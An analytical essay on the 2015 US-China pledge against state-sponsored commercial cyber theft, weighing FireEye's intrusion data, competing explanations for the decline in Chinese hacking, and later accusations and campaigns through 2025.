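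The promise to help with investigations is broader and covers malicious activity of any kind, so Washington could ask for China's help over the OPM theft, which the pledge did not forbid. Around the time of Meng's visit, Chinese authorities arrested a handful of hackers they connected to the break-in. After the first ministerial dialogue that December, Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the break-in to be a criminal case, not a state attack. The Chinese government was itself the leading suspect, and Washington did not comment on the finding.

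### What each side gained

Obama got Xi to agree publicly to a distinction that China had not previously accepted, and he gave up little in return. He said at the news conference that the US government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain", so by his account the new rule required no change in American conduct. He also did not promise to drop sanctions. He said he would use them if necessary, and that the question now was "are words followed by actions?"

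Xi got the state visit Beijing wanted, including a 21-gun salute, and the United States did not impose sanctions. An unnamed American official told *The Washington Post* that China clearly aimed to keep the dispute from disrupting the visit. Obama left office without using the April order against China. China also resumed formal talks on hacking, this time at ministerial level, although Washington had not withdrawn the indictment that led China to suspend the working group.

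Xi had also said before the summit that his government did not steal commercial secrets in any form, so neither president admitted that anything would have to change. That made the pledge easier to accept but left the two governments with no agreed baseline for measuring progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* raised the possibility that the agreement was only a tactical move to avoid sanctions. Avoiding sanctions was almost certainly part of the motive, but a government can keep a promise it made under pressure, and only the later record of intrusions can show whether China did.

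### Three ministerial meetings

The dialogue began on time, on 1 December 2015, when Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Jeh Johnson met Guo Shengkun, China's state councillor and minister of public security, in Washington. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), they agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. They also planned a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident, and gave their staff until the next meeting to work out the hotline's procedures.

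In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, Lynch and Johnson had described the dialogue as a way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments. Its membership did not quite suit that purpose. The Chinese delegation in December came from seven bodies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. It did not include the PLA, which employed the five officers the Americans had charged.

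The second meeting was in Beijing in June 2016. Johnson had cancelled his trip after the mass shooting in Orlando, and Suzanne Spaulding, an under secretary in his department, met with Guo in his place, according to The Diplomat's *China US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). By then officials had held the tabletop exercise, and the experts on norms had met for the first time. The two sides had settled the hotline's scope and procedures and would test it before September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016). They also agreed to share samples of malicious software and to prioritize cases of commercial cyber theft.

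Lynch, Johnson and Guo all attended the third meeting, in Washington on 7 December 2016, so the governments had met as often as they had promised. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), they repeated the pledge and welcomed the launch of the hotline. They also decided to "continue to use" it, which implies earlier use, though that could have been only the planned test. Neither government has published a record of a call, so the hotline's practical value is unknown.

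Officials had held the seminars planned for that year on protecting networks and on terrorists' use of the internet. The summary does not mention the group on norms or the second tabletop exercise, which had been planned for before this meeting. CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016) quotes Guo as saying that the dialogue had brought "tangible results". Rice was more reserved, and after the meeting she spoke to Guo about the importance of "fully adhering" to the 2015 commitments, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). The ministers also recommended meeting once a year instead of twice, with the next meeting in 2017, when Donald Trump would be president.

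## Whether Chinese commercial hacking fell after the pledge

By December 2016, security firms and American officials broadly agreed that Chinese hacking of Western organisations had fallen steeply. They disagreed about why, because most of the fall had come before Obama and Xi announced the pledge.

### FireEye's count

The fullest public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (June 2016), a report by FireEye, the American security company that by then owned Mandiant. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in support of the Chinese state, and counted 262 compromises between February 2013 and May 2016. Of these, 182 were on American networks and 80 were in 25 other countries, most often Britain and Japan. One victim was a privately held Chinese conglomerate.

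A compromise meant that hackers had got into a network remotely, even if they took nothing. Failed attempts did not count. FireEye learned of the break-ins from clients who called in its investigators, from networks it monitored for customers and from data collected by its products. It linked them to China by combining clues such as the malware's language settings, the hackers' working hours and their choice of victims. The victims included public bodies as well as companies, so the figures include a good deal of spying that the pledge allows.

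The main result is a chart of "active" compromises in each month. FireEye did not define "active", but the monthly figures add up to far more than 262, so its analysts evidently counted each compromise in every month that it continued. A compromise that lasted from March through October would have added one to each of those eight monthly figures.

FireEye printed no values on the chart. Some of the values appear in The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test*, Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). Chua (2017) estimated others by eye in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

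| Month | Active compromises | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Over 60 | The Hill |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | Over 70 | Dark Reading |
| December 2014 | About 35 | Chua |
| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
| August 2015 | About 15 | Chua |
| September 2015 | About 10 | Chua; MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Under 5 | Dark Reading |

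The number of active groups fell too. FireEye had tracked roughly 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

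### When the fall came

Chua puts the figure for May 2016 at 3, about 67 below the peak. About 60 of that fall, or nine-tenths, came before the pledge on 25 September 2015. In a 2017 article for The Cipher Brief, a security news site, FireEye gave a higher figure for the time of the pledge, around two dozen operations, which would mean that about 70 per cent of the fall came before it.

FireEye described a decline that had been under way since mid-2014, but there seem to have been two separate drops. The count halved between April and December 2014, then stopped falling, and was slightly higher in July 2015 than it had been in December. By early September it had fallen to about 10. FireEye suggested that this second drop was "possibly orchestrated" to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

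A straight line from 2013 to 2015 makes it look as though hacking would have kept falling whatever the presidents agreed. But if it had levelled off at 35 to 40, the summer drop needs a separate explanation, and the approaching summit is the obvious one. The size of that drop is uncertain because the July figure comes from FireEye and the August figure is Chua's estimate.

Chua argues that the pledge also sped up the decline, because the count fell by 57 per cent between December 2014 and August 2015 and by 70 per cent between September 2015 and May 2016. This argument is weak. The second percentage rests on a fall from 10 to 3, and a final count of 4 would have made it 60 per cent. The decline also slowed in absolute terms, from about 1.5 compromises a month before the pledge to about 0.5 a month after it, according to the lines Chua fitted to the data. Chua also credits the pledge with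 steadying the count, which varied much less from month to month after September 2015, but small counts usually vary less than large ones.

Because so few break-ins were left, the size of any further fall is weak evidence of the pledge's effect. Whether the number stayed low is more informative, and it did until at least May 2016. FireEye later judged that the agreement "locked in a trend" that had begun years before.

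### What FireEye may have missed

The figures are least reliable for the months after the pledge. Victims often discover a break-in long after it happens, and Unit 61398 had typically kept its access for about a year. If hackers entered a network in January 2016 and the victim had not noticed by June, that break-in is missing from the chart. When the study came out, a post on emptywheel, a national security blog, noted that the numbers might rise as more companies called in FireEye. Some of the fall from 10 to 3 may reflect late discovery.

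FireEye's analysts thought their customers gave a reasonable picture of Chinese activity. Oren Falkowitz, a former National Security Agency analyst who ran another security firm, disagreed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*, he called the data "a small sample size". If hackers had moved from large companies to small suppliers that could not afford FireEye, its count would have fallen even if the hackers were stealing just as much.

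FireEye's finding that Chinese hacking had declined went against its commercial interest. In August 2016 the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. Executives blamed the decline, which was also a convenient excuse for poor sales, but FireEye had published its study two months earlier.

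The hardest problem is telling commercial theft from military spying. FireEye listed ten cases from around and after the pledge. In some, the hackers wanted files on navigation software or American military projects, which could serve an army, an industry or both. Others, such as attacks on a healthcare organisation, a media company and several semiconductor firms, look more commercial. FireEye did not report seeing hackers take business files out of the network in any of these cases after the pledge, though in two they had prepared files for transfer. It could not see what anyone meant to do with the files.

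FireEye did not claim that Beijing directed all 72 groups. It thought they included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers and officials. So even a perfect count of Chinese break-ins would not show how many breached the pledge.

### What other firms and officials found

In October 2015, the pledge seemed to have failed immediately. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, announced that its software had stopped hackers associated with the Chinese government from breaking into seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) reported that the attacks began on 26 September. CrowdStrike's timeline listed 11 attempts, the first while Xi was still in the United States (Addady, 2015).

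emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof* (2015) objected that nobody can know what hackers would have done with files they never got. Governments also hack technology companies for ordinary spying, and even drug companies can count as critical infrastructure. The objection is sound as far as proof goes, though theft of commercial secrets remained a likely motive. Three weeks was also a short time in which to call off operations already under way.

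CrowdStrike later changed its assessment. In October 2016 its co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, called the change in Chinese behaviour "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years", a remark that Chua quotes. That December he agreed with Obama's statement that China's commercial hacking had fallen but not ended.

Two other firms dated the drop to the pledge rather than to 2014. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, told Dark Reading that Chinese-speaking groups had gone silent in the United States and Britain. Xi had made a similar promise to the British prime minister, David Cameron, in October 2015. Symantec (2017) reported, in a passage that Chua quotes, that detections of Chinese espionage software had "dropped considerably" after the agreement. Raiu's interview remarks and Symantec's report, which gave no figures, are weaker evidence than a monthly series.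 But the two companies have different customers from FireEye's, so their findings are a reason not to treat FireEye's dates as settled.

American officials took longer to take a public position. In early June 2016 the State Department's senior cyber official said it was too soon to tell whether the agreement was working. After FireEye published its study, an unnamed official quoted by NDTV said the government was "still doing an assessment". Soon afterwards John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, said "there has been a change", the clearest statement up to then, but added that people disagreed about how long it might last.

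In May 2017 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2017) that Chinese activity was continuing at "volumes significantly lower" than before September 2015. Coats attributed this to private security experts, so it may have rested partly on the same companies' figures. The 2018 version of the assessment, reproduced by AFCEA, a military communications association, attributed it to the intelligence agencies as well.

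Chua tried two further measures, the first of which was a public log of cyberattacks worldwide kept by Paolo Passeri, an Italian security engineer. The monthly average rose from 73 attacks in 2014 to 85 in 2015 and 89 in 2016. Chua thought the slower rise after the pledge might reflect Chinese restraint, but the log does not separate Chinese attacks from others, so it is very weak evidence of that.

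The second measure borrowed a legal framework. Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer, had proposed seven criteria for deciding whether a cyber operation amounts to a use of force:

- severity, meaning how much harm it does
- immediacy, meaning how soon the harm follows
- directness, meaning how closely the act leads to the harm
- invasiveness, meaning how far it intrudes into a protected system
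- measurability, meaning how easily others can quantify the harm
- presumptive legitimacy, meaning whether international law would normally permit such an act
- responsibility, meaning how closely a state is involved

In a thesis, Chua adapted a set of criteria to measure compliance with the pledge. Chua scored 16 attacks on American targets, all attributed to China, from 1 to 100 on each criterion, with higher scores for conduct further from the pledge. Severity scores fell by about two points a year. Responsibility scores rose, which Chua took to mean that investigators were getting better at identifying Chinese hackers.

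These scores deserve little weight. Chua assigned them personally, and few of the 16 attacks came after the pledge. The trend lines begin years earlier, so they show a long drift rather than a change in September 2015. The scale gives civilian targets higher scores, and the scores fell, which implies that hackers were turning towards government and military targets. But Chua concludes that they were turning towards civilian targets, which would count against the pledge.

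### The pledge and American pressure

No single cause accounts for both drops. The American criminal charges and Xi's tighter control of the army are about equally plausible explanations for the drop in 2014. The approaching summit is the most plausible explanation for the drop in the summer of 2015. A transfer of work to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) may have changed who did the hacking and how, but it probably did not cause most of the decline.

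If the pledge reduced hacking, the fall should have come after the announcement or while officials were preparing it, affected commercial targets more than government ones, and occurred across every Chinese agency. The timing fits the second drop but not the first, and the targets fit fairly well. According to a US counterintelligence report quoted by Defense One (2018), most detected Chinese operations against American private industry focused on defence contractors with security clearances and on technology and communications firms that support government and private networks. Hacking either group can serve ordinary espionage.

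Not every agency seems to have stopped, however. In February 2016 CrowdStrike told The Christian Science Monitor that it had found more evidence that China's civilian security agencies were hacking foreign healthcare and technology firms to benefit the Chinese economy. FireEye came to view the pledge more favourably. In 2016 it called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes", but its chief intelligence strategist, Christopher Porter, later told Geller, a *Politico* reporter, that the agreement "definitely worked", though it set a narrow rule that Beijing had worked around.

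The charges against five officers in May 2014 came just before the first drop. If the charges caused it, PLA hackers should have pulled back first, and American victims should have benefited most. Current and former officials told *The Washington Post* that the PLA had scaled back its commercial theft after the charges and had not substantially resumed it, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015). They were crediting an American policy, so their account may be biased. FireEye also described a group that broke into several American organisations up to 2014, then apparently left American targets alone but kept hacking in Taiwan, India and Japan. Separate monthly figures for American and foreign victims would be a much better test, but FireEye did not publish them.

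Publicity without charges seems to have achieved little, since the count was still above 70 in April 2014, more than a year after Mandiant exposed Unit 61398.

The threat of sanctions fits the timing of the decline imperfectly. Obama signed the sanctions order in April 2015, and three months later the count was at least as high as it had been at the start of the year. Chua estimates that it had already fallen to about 15 in August, but the press didn't report the planned sanctions until August 30. Chinese officials may have heard of the plans earlier, though, and the threat could help explain why the hackers did not return after the summit.

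Matt Tait, a security researcher, marked American punitive measures on FireEye's chart and found that the main turning points coincided with them. Chua, who reproduces the chart, replies that the count kept falling in 2016 without new measures. The timing is also weak evidence that the measures caused the changes, because American and Chinese leaders took so many relevant steps in 2014 and 2015 that almost any turning point would have been close to one of them.

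### Xi's control of the army

Xi also had domestic reasons to rein in the PLA's hackers. Some apparently sold their services on the side. In its article for The Cipher Brief, FireEye said Chinese groups, including government ones, were famous for this, and that some attacked Chinese companies as well as American ones. Xi may have seen these hackers as a source of private wealth and power inside the army. The anti-corruption campaign had begun by early 2013, and in February 2014 Xi took charge of a new Communist Party body on internet security. In January 2015 investigators opened cases against 16 senior officers.

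On 31 December 2015 the PLA moved most of its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force under the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. It took in parts of the Third Department, the signals intelligence agency behind the Westinghouse and SolarWorld thefts, and the Fourth Department, which handled electronic warfare. The Strategist, an Australian security policy site, suggests that commanders wanted these units to prepare for war instead of stealing for companies. In early 2016 Major General Hao Yeli, a former deputy head of the Fourth Department, wrote about the need to counter a "guilty presumption" that China's cyber troops mainly stole intellectual property.

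If this campaign caused the fall in hacking, the decline should have been gradual and spread across many countries, and PLA groups should have cut back most, especially on thefts with little value to the state. The 2014 figures fit this explanation, as does FireEye's finding of a general decline in the United States and 25 other countries. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was living up to the agreement because it wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. He thought the end of commercial hacking did little harm to China as a whole but was "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units".

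The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The Strategic Support Force was created after nearly all of the fall, so only the earlier steps could have caused it. In the cases against the 16 officers, MIT Technology Review mentions sales of posts and ranks, not of stolen files. Some commercial hacking was also not private business. In 2012 the state oil company CNOOC asked Chinese military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies to help it in negotiations, according to The Strategist. A campaign against moonlighting would not have stopped requests like that. Such a campaign also does not explain why the count dropped from 40 to 10 in the two months before a state visit in particular.

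### Better-hidden hackers at the MSS

Many analysts believe that the hacking moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors. Mozur and Buckley wrote in *China's spies for hire* that Xi transferred responsibility for hacking to the ministry after a series of sloppy attacks and the military reorganisation. A later Justice Department indictment describes one such contractor, Hainan Xiandun, whose employees allegedly hacked foreign governments, companies and universities.

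If the theft had merely moved from the PLA to the MSS, MSS groups should have taken over the PLA's commercial targets and used stealthier methods, and victims should have discovered many of the break-ins later. CrowdStrike's findings of February 2016 fit a takeover by MSS groups. Some evidence also points to stealthier methods. According to Defense One, Chinese hackers inserted malicious code into CCleaner, a popular program for removing unwanted files, before its maker shipped it, so customers installed the code along with the program.

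The groups that analysts could follow closely did not become much stealthier. APT3, a group that researchers have connected to the MSS, carried out more than 75 breaches between 2005 and 2016, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*, so it was active long before the supposed transfer. Chua notes that in 2016 it still used the same remote-access software and relied on flaws in Internet Explorer and Flash. In late 2017, CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* described a more selective style of Chinese hacking that still used a familiar tool, China Chopper. All of this evidence comes from hackers who got caught, so it cannot show how good the others had become.

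If dozens of hidden break-ins had replaced the old ones, companies should have found many of them over the next two years. Yet in 2018 American intelligence agencies still judged Chinese activity to be well below its level before the pledge. The Ministry of State Security probably took over some of the commercial hacking, breaking in less often and choosing victims more carefully.

The damage may have fallen less than the number of intrusions, because one well-chosen design can be worth more than the contents of 20 random networks. Lewis told The Hill that the real test was whether competing products made from stolen designs disappeared from the market, which would take years to determine.

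### Other countries and insiders

Hackers who left American networks may have moved to targets elsewhere. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a Kaspersky finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. Symantec reported that APT3, which it calls Buckeye, had shifted its focus from Western targets to Hong Kong. FireEye saw Chinese groups send deceptive emails to Taiwanese news organisations, the Mongolian government and dissidents in Hong Kong.

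The timing fits the second drop, but most of these targets are political or military. A Mongolian ministry, for example, would not have held the American prices that a Chinese manufacturer would want. The hackers seem to have received new assignments rather than continuing the old ones in another country.

The pledge did not cover theft by insiders. A company that could no longer get designs from army hackers might bribe an employee of a foreign firm or hire away one of its engineers. FireEye would not have counted either as a break-in, so its figures cannot show whether such theft increased as hacking fell. emptywheel pointed out that even a Chinese copy of an American drug would not prove that hackers had stolen the formula.

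## The cyber pledge after 2016

The meeting the ministers had planned for 2017 went ahead under a new name. At their first summit, at Mar-a-Lago in Florida in April 2017, Trump and Xi set up four dialogues, one of them on law enforcement and cybersecurity. Guo Shengkun met Attorney General Jeff Sessions and the acting homeland security secretary, Elaine Duke, in Washington on 4 October. USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* calls the new dialogue a "continuation and expansion" of the 2015 cybercrime dialogue.

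The official summary, the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, repeats the pledge almost word for word, including the phrase "knowingly support" and the test of competitive advantage. The two sides also declared that every document from the three earlier meetings remained valid and that they intended to keep using the hotline. Trump's administration thus kept Obama's agreement unchanged.

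Hacking was now only one of four subjects, alongside drugs, fugitives and the return of Chinese citizens whom American courts had ordered to leave. On returns, the two sides set a 30-day limit for issuing travel documents and gave themselves three months to agree on a process, but they set no deadlines on hacking. Xinhua's *Law enforcement, cybersecurity dialogue strengthens China-U.S. cooperation* (2017) stressed closer cooperation in all four fields. Both sides hoped that progress would allow another round in 2018, but neither government announced one, and the series appears to have ended with this one.

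Less than two months after the meeting, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three men connected with Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. The men had allegedly broken into Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. The prosecutors described the motive as "commercial advantage and private financial gain", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Trimble theft allegedly ran from December 2015 to March 2016, starting within three months of the pledge, and the stolen files would have helped a competitor build a similar product. But the prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering or supporting the theft, which a breach of the pledge would require.

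### The accusations of 2018

The first formal American accusation came from trade officials. On 22 March 2018 Trump signed a memorandum ordering action on tariffs after an investigation under Section 301, a law that allows the United States to retaliate against unfair trade practices. The memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) lists hacking as its fourth finding. It says that China "conducts and supports" theft from the networks of American companies, and that this theft serves military modernisation as well as economic development. The pledge did not cover theft for military purposes, so the finding goes beyond accusing China of breaking it.

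Other parts of the government were more cautious. In July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence and might seek more dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). American intelligence agencies were still reporting that year that Chinese activity was well below its pre-pledge level. Those positions are compatible, because hackers can break into fewer companies and still steal from some of them for commercial reasons.

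On 8 November 2018 a journalist asked Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official and former White House cybersecurity coordinator, whether China was violating the agreement. "We think they are," Joyce replied, adding that attacks had nonetheless dropped "dramatically" since 2015. He said compliance was "not black and white" but that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next day Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the accusations had no factual basis. The South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*, which carries the Reuters report, wrongly describes the agreement as covering government data too.

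Joyce also said the resurgence had occurred "over the last year", according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*, which puts its start in late 2017. The article says the hackers were people based in China and only "sometimes" the government itself. According to MeriTalk's *Joyce*, he described a gradual erosion in behaviour and did not think "a switch was flipped". His judgement was informed by access to secret evidence, but he gave no figures.

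The criminal cases announced that autumn do little to support it. In October prosecutors charged ten people, including MSS officers, over a plot to steal the design of an airliner engine while a Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar one. That is a clear case of commercial cyber theft, but the hacking allegedly ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge. In the other major case, prosecutors accused a state-owned chipmaker, Fujian Jinhua, of obtaining secrets from the American company Micron through former employees. The pledge doesn't cover that kind of theft, and an American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

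### The APT10 indictment

The case announced on 20 December 2018 was much stronger. Prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of a hacking group that security researchers call APT10. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* says they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted "in association with" the MSS bureau there.

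APT10 allegedly targeted managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. The hackers put malware on a provider's machines, disguised it as ordinary system files and stole administrators' passwords. The passwords let them enter the networks of the provider's clients, where they packed files into encrypted archives. They moved the archives through another client's computers before sending them out, which made the theft harder to trace. One break-in at a provider could expose many companies, so a count of intrusions would understate the damage.

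The indictment mixes conduct that the pledge forbids with conduct that it allows or that came before it. A separate campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies began in about 2006. The group also took personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which is traditional espionage. The campaign against service providers comes closest to what the pledge forbids. It began by 2014, and its victims included a mining company, a drilling company and a supplier to carmakers, whose files a spy service would have little reason to want for itself.

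The published summary does not include the date of each theft or the name of any Chinese company that received stolen material, so the intent to help companies has to be inferred. Rosenstein inferred it in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* because many of the victims worked in the ten industries promoted by China's Made in China 2025 policy. The argument is reasonable, but those industries are broad enough to include a large share of the world's advanced manufacturers.

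In *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, British officials date the campaign against service providers to "at least 2016", after the pledge, and judge it "highly likely" that the hackers used their access for commercial espionage. Two governments were thus making the same accusation, but they share intelligence, so their judgments were not entirely independent.

Even US officials differed in how firmly they accused China of breaking the pledge. Rosenstein said that the alleged activity "violates the commitment" China had made. *Joint Statement* (Pompeo and Nielsen, 2018), issued the same day by the secretaries of state and homeland security, said only that they were "concerned that this activity violates" it. Beijing called the accusations "slanderous" and asked Washington to withdraw the charges, according to City AM's *China rebuffs accusations of major cyber hacks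 on UK and US*. Neither Zhu nor Zhang has stood trial. The British assessment makes it likely that the allegations are true. If they are, part of the MSS never kept the pledge, because APT10 was active before, during and after the summit.

### The copies of the pledge

The APT10 case was also relevant to similar promises China had made to other governments. Xi gave one to Britain in October 2015. The next month, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted a weaker version that described what countries "should" do. Germany obtained a bilateral version in June 2016, the Asia-Pacific group APEC adopted one that November, and Australia and China reaffirmed the G20 commitment to each other in 2017.

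Britain was the most direct, saying in December 2018 that elements of the Chinese government were not upholding the bilateral agreement. It had never before publicly blamed any part of that government for a hacking campaign. The head of GCSB, New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, said in *Cyber campaign attributed to China* that the campaign ran counter to the APEC commitment. The Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018) expressed "serious concern" and called on all countries, "including China", to keep their promises, but did not explicitly say that China had broken one. By July 2021 its tone was firmer, and the Australian Government's *Australia joins international partners in attribution of malicious cyber activity to China* (2021) said that China "must adhere" to its commitments.

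Germany's version of the pledge worked no better. In January 2022 its domestic intelligence service warned that a Chinese group, APT27, was breaking into German companies and might be trying to steal trade secrets. In 2024 the German government blamed Chinese state hackers for a 2021 intrusion at the federal mapping agency, but the pledge did not cover government bodies.

None of these copies of the pledge included a way to judge complaints. They did give other governments their own Chinese commitments to cite, so China could not treat the matter as a dispute with Washington alone. This made the accusations more embarrassing, but there is no sign that it stopped the hacking.

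### Microsoft Exchange and the charges of 2021

Over the next two years American prosecutors brought several more cases against Chinese hackers. *United States Joins with Allies, Including NATO, to Attribute Malicious Cyber Activities* (Eichensehr 2021) treats three of them as accusations that China had violated the deal, though some fit better than others. The hackers who took records on 78 million people from the health insurer Anthem had finished by January 2015, before the deal was made. The army officers charged over the 2017 break-in at Equifax, a credit reporting agency, mainly took personal data, though prosecutors also accused them of stealing the company's database designs. The July 2020 case fits best. Prosecutors accused two men of stealing from hundreds of victims over a decade and looking for weaknesses at companies researching Covid-19, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes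 for the MSS.

In January 2020 the two governments signed a binding trade agreement that required China to treat "electronic intrusions" as a form of trade secret theft in its civil law. Under this rule, a Chinese firm that hacked a rival would be liable in a lawsuit, but the agreement did not renew the two governments' pledge about their own conduct.

On 19 July 2021 the United States and its allies blamed China for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers. The hackers had used four flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, and left small programs that let them back in even after the company repaired the flaws. Eichensehr writes that the attack reached an estimated 30,000 servers in the United States. British officials counted more than a quarter of a million worldwide.

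Governments differed on who was responsible, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) thought the differences raised questions about the future of international rules on hacking. Washington blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security "with a high degree of confidence". Australia said the ministry itself had exploited the flaws. NATO only acknowledged statements by individual members, and the European Union asked China not to allow such activity from its territory. According to The Phnom Penh Post's *Beijing*, Biden told reporters that the Chinese government was "not doing this themselves" but was protecting the hackers and perhaps accommodating them. Doing so would still count as support under the pledge if officials knew about the hacking and its purpose was commercial.

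Nobody in Washington showed that the Microsoft Exchange attack broke the pledge. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) describes the attack as "cyber espionage" and does not assess it against the pledge. The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern* judges that the attack was highly likely to enable large-scale espionage, including the acquisition of intellectual property. This describes an opportunity for theft but does not establish that theft occurred. On the public evidence, the attack was reckless and harmed many small organisations, but it falls outside the text of the pledge.

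American officials did invoke the pledge that day, over the charges against four MSS hackers from the Hainan Xiandun operation. The White House said much of their alleged activity stood "in stark contrast" to China's commitments. The hackers allegedly operated in at least a dozen countries until 2018, taking research on an Ebola vaccine and information that could help Chinese state-owned companies win foreign railway contracts. Prosecutors alleged all three elements of a breach, namely a government agency, stolen secrets and a benefit to companies, although some of the thefts came before the September 2015 pledge.

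The United States announced charges but no sanctions. Britain asked China to "reaffirm" its 2015 promise even though China was accused of breaking it, which suggests the British government thought the promise had lapsed in practice.

### Beijing's denials and counter-accusations

China's reply has hardly changed since 2014. Officials deny the hacking, demand that Washington drop the charges and say that China is the real victim. *China rejects Microsoft hacking charges, accuses U.S. of cyberespionage* (Los Angeles Times, 2021), an Associated Press story, reports that they did all three the day after the Exchange announcement. Foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian told the allies to "stop pouring dirty water" and accused the United States of attacking Chinese government, scientific and aviation institutions for 11 years, according to WCLK (2021). This accusation matches a 2020 report by the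 Chinese security company Qihoo 360, which attributed the attacks to the CIA.

Zhao also told reporters, at a briefing published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that Chinese institutions had captured 42 million samples of malicious software in 2020, and that 53 per cent of those from overseas came from the United States. These figures show very little about American policy, because hackers of every nationality rent American servers and the count does not separate spies from ordinary criminals.

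The pledge would allow most of the American operations that China describes. A possible exception dates from December 2024, when China's national cyber emergency centre said that the United States had hacked two large Chinese technology organisations, one of them working on advanced materials, to steal trade secrets. The pledge binds both governments, so American agencies would have broken it if they had passed the secrets to American companies. The centre did not identify any company that received them, and the APT10 indictment does not identify any recipients either.

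Chinese officials have never claimed a right to steal for companies. They deny the thefts but do not dispute the rule against them, which does them no harm as long as nobody can prove the thefts to their satisfaction.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The hacking campaigns that have most alarmed American officials since 2023 raise a different problem, the possible disruption of essential services. In May 2023 Microsoft and several allied governments disclosed that a Chinese state group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American infrastructure operators, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. In February 2024 American agencies said that the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. The affected sectors included energy, water, transport and communications, and the agencies concluded that the group was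 preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

Volt Typhoon falls outside the pledge because its hackers were not stealing business secrets to help companies. Its hacking is hard to reconcile with the United Nations norm against damaging critical infrastructure, which both governments welcomed in 2015, but gaining access to a water utility is not the same as damaging it. Beijing publicly calls the group an American invention. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 that the Americans present understood as admitting to the hacking and linking it to American support for Taiwan.

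Salt Typhoon, a spying operation against telephone companies, became public in 2024. The hackers broke into at least nine American carriers and collected records of who had called whom. They also intercepted some calls and messages of people involved in politics. The victims were private companies, but the hackers wanted information about the customers, so the pledge does not apply.

Private firms seem to have helped the campaign's hackers. In 2025 the United States and a dozen other countries named three Chinese technology companies as suppliers to them. The Royal Australian Air Force's *UK, US and allies call out Chinese tech firms* summarises such an accusation, in which the main targets were telecommunications and transport. The companies were working for the state, which is the reverse of the arrangement the pledge forbids.

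### Commercial theft up to 2026

Commercial theft has continued, though nobody has published a series like FireEye's that would allow a comparison with 2013. In 2022 the security firm Cybereason described a Chinese group that had spent about three years inside the networks of some 30 manufacturing and technology companies, and estimated that the group had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of designs and other files. US intelligence agencies said in their 2025 threat assessment that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America.

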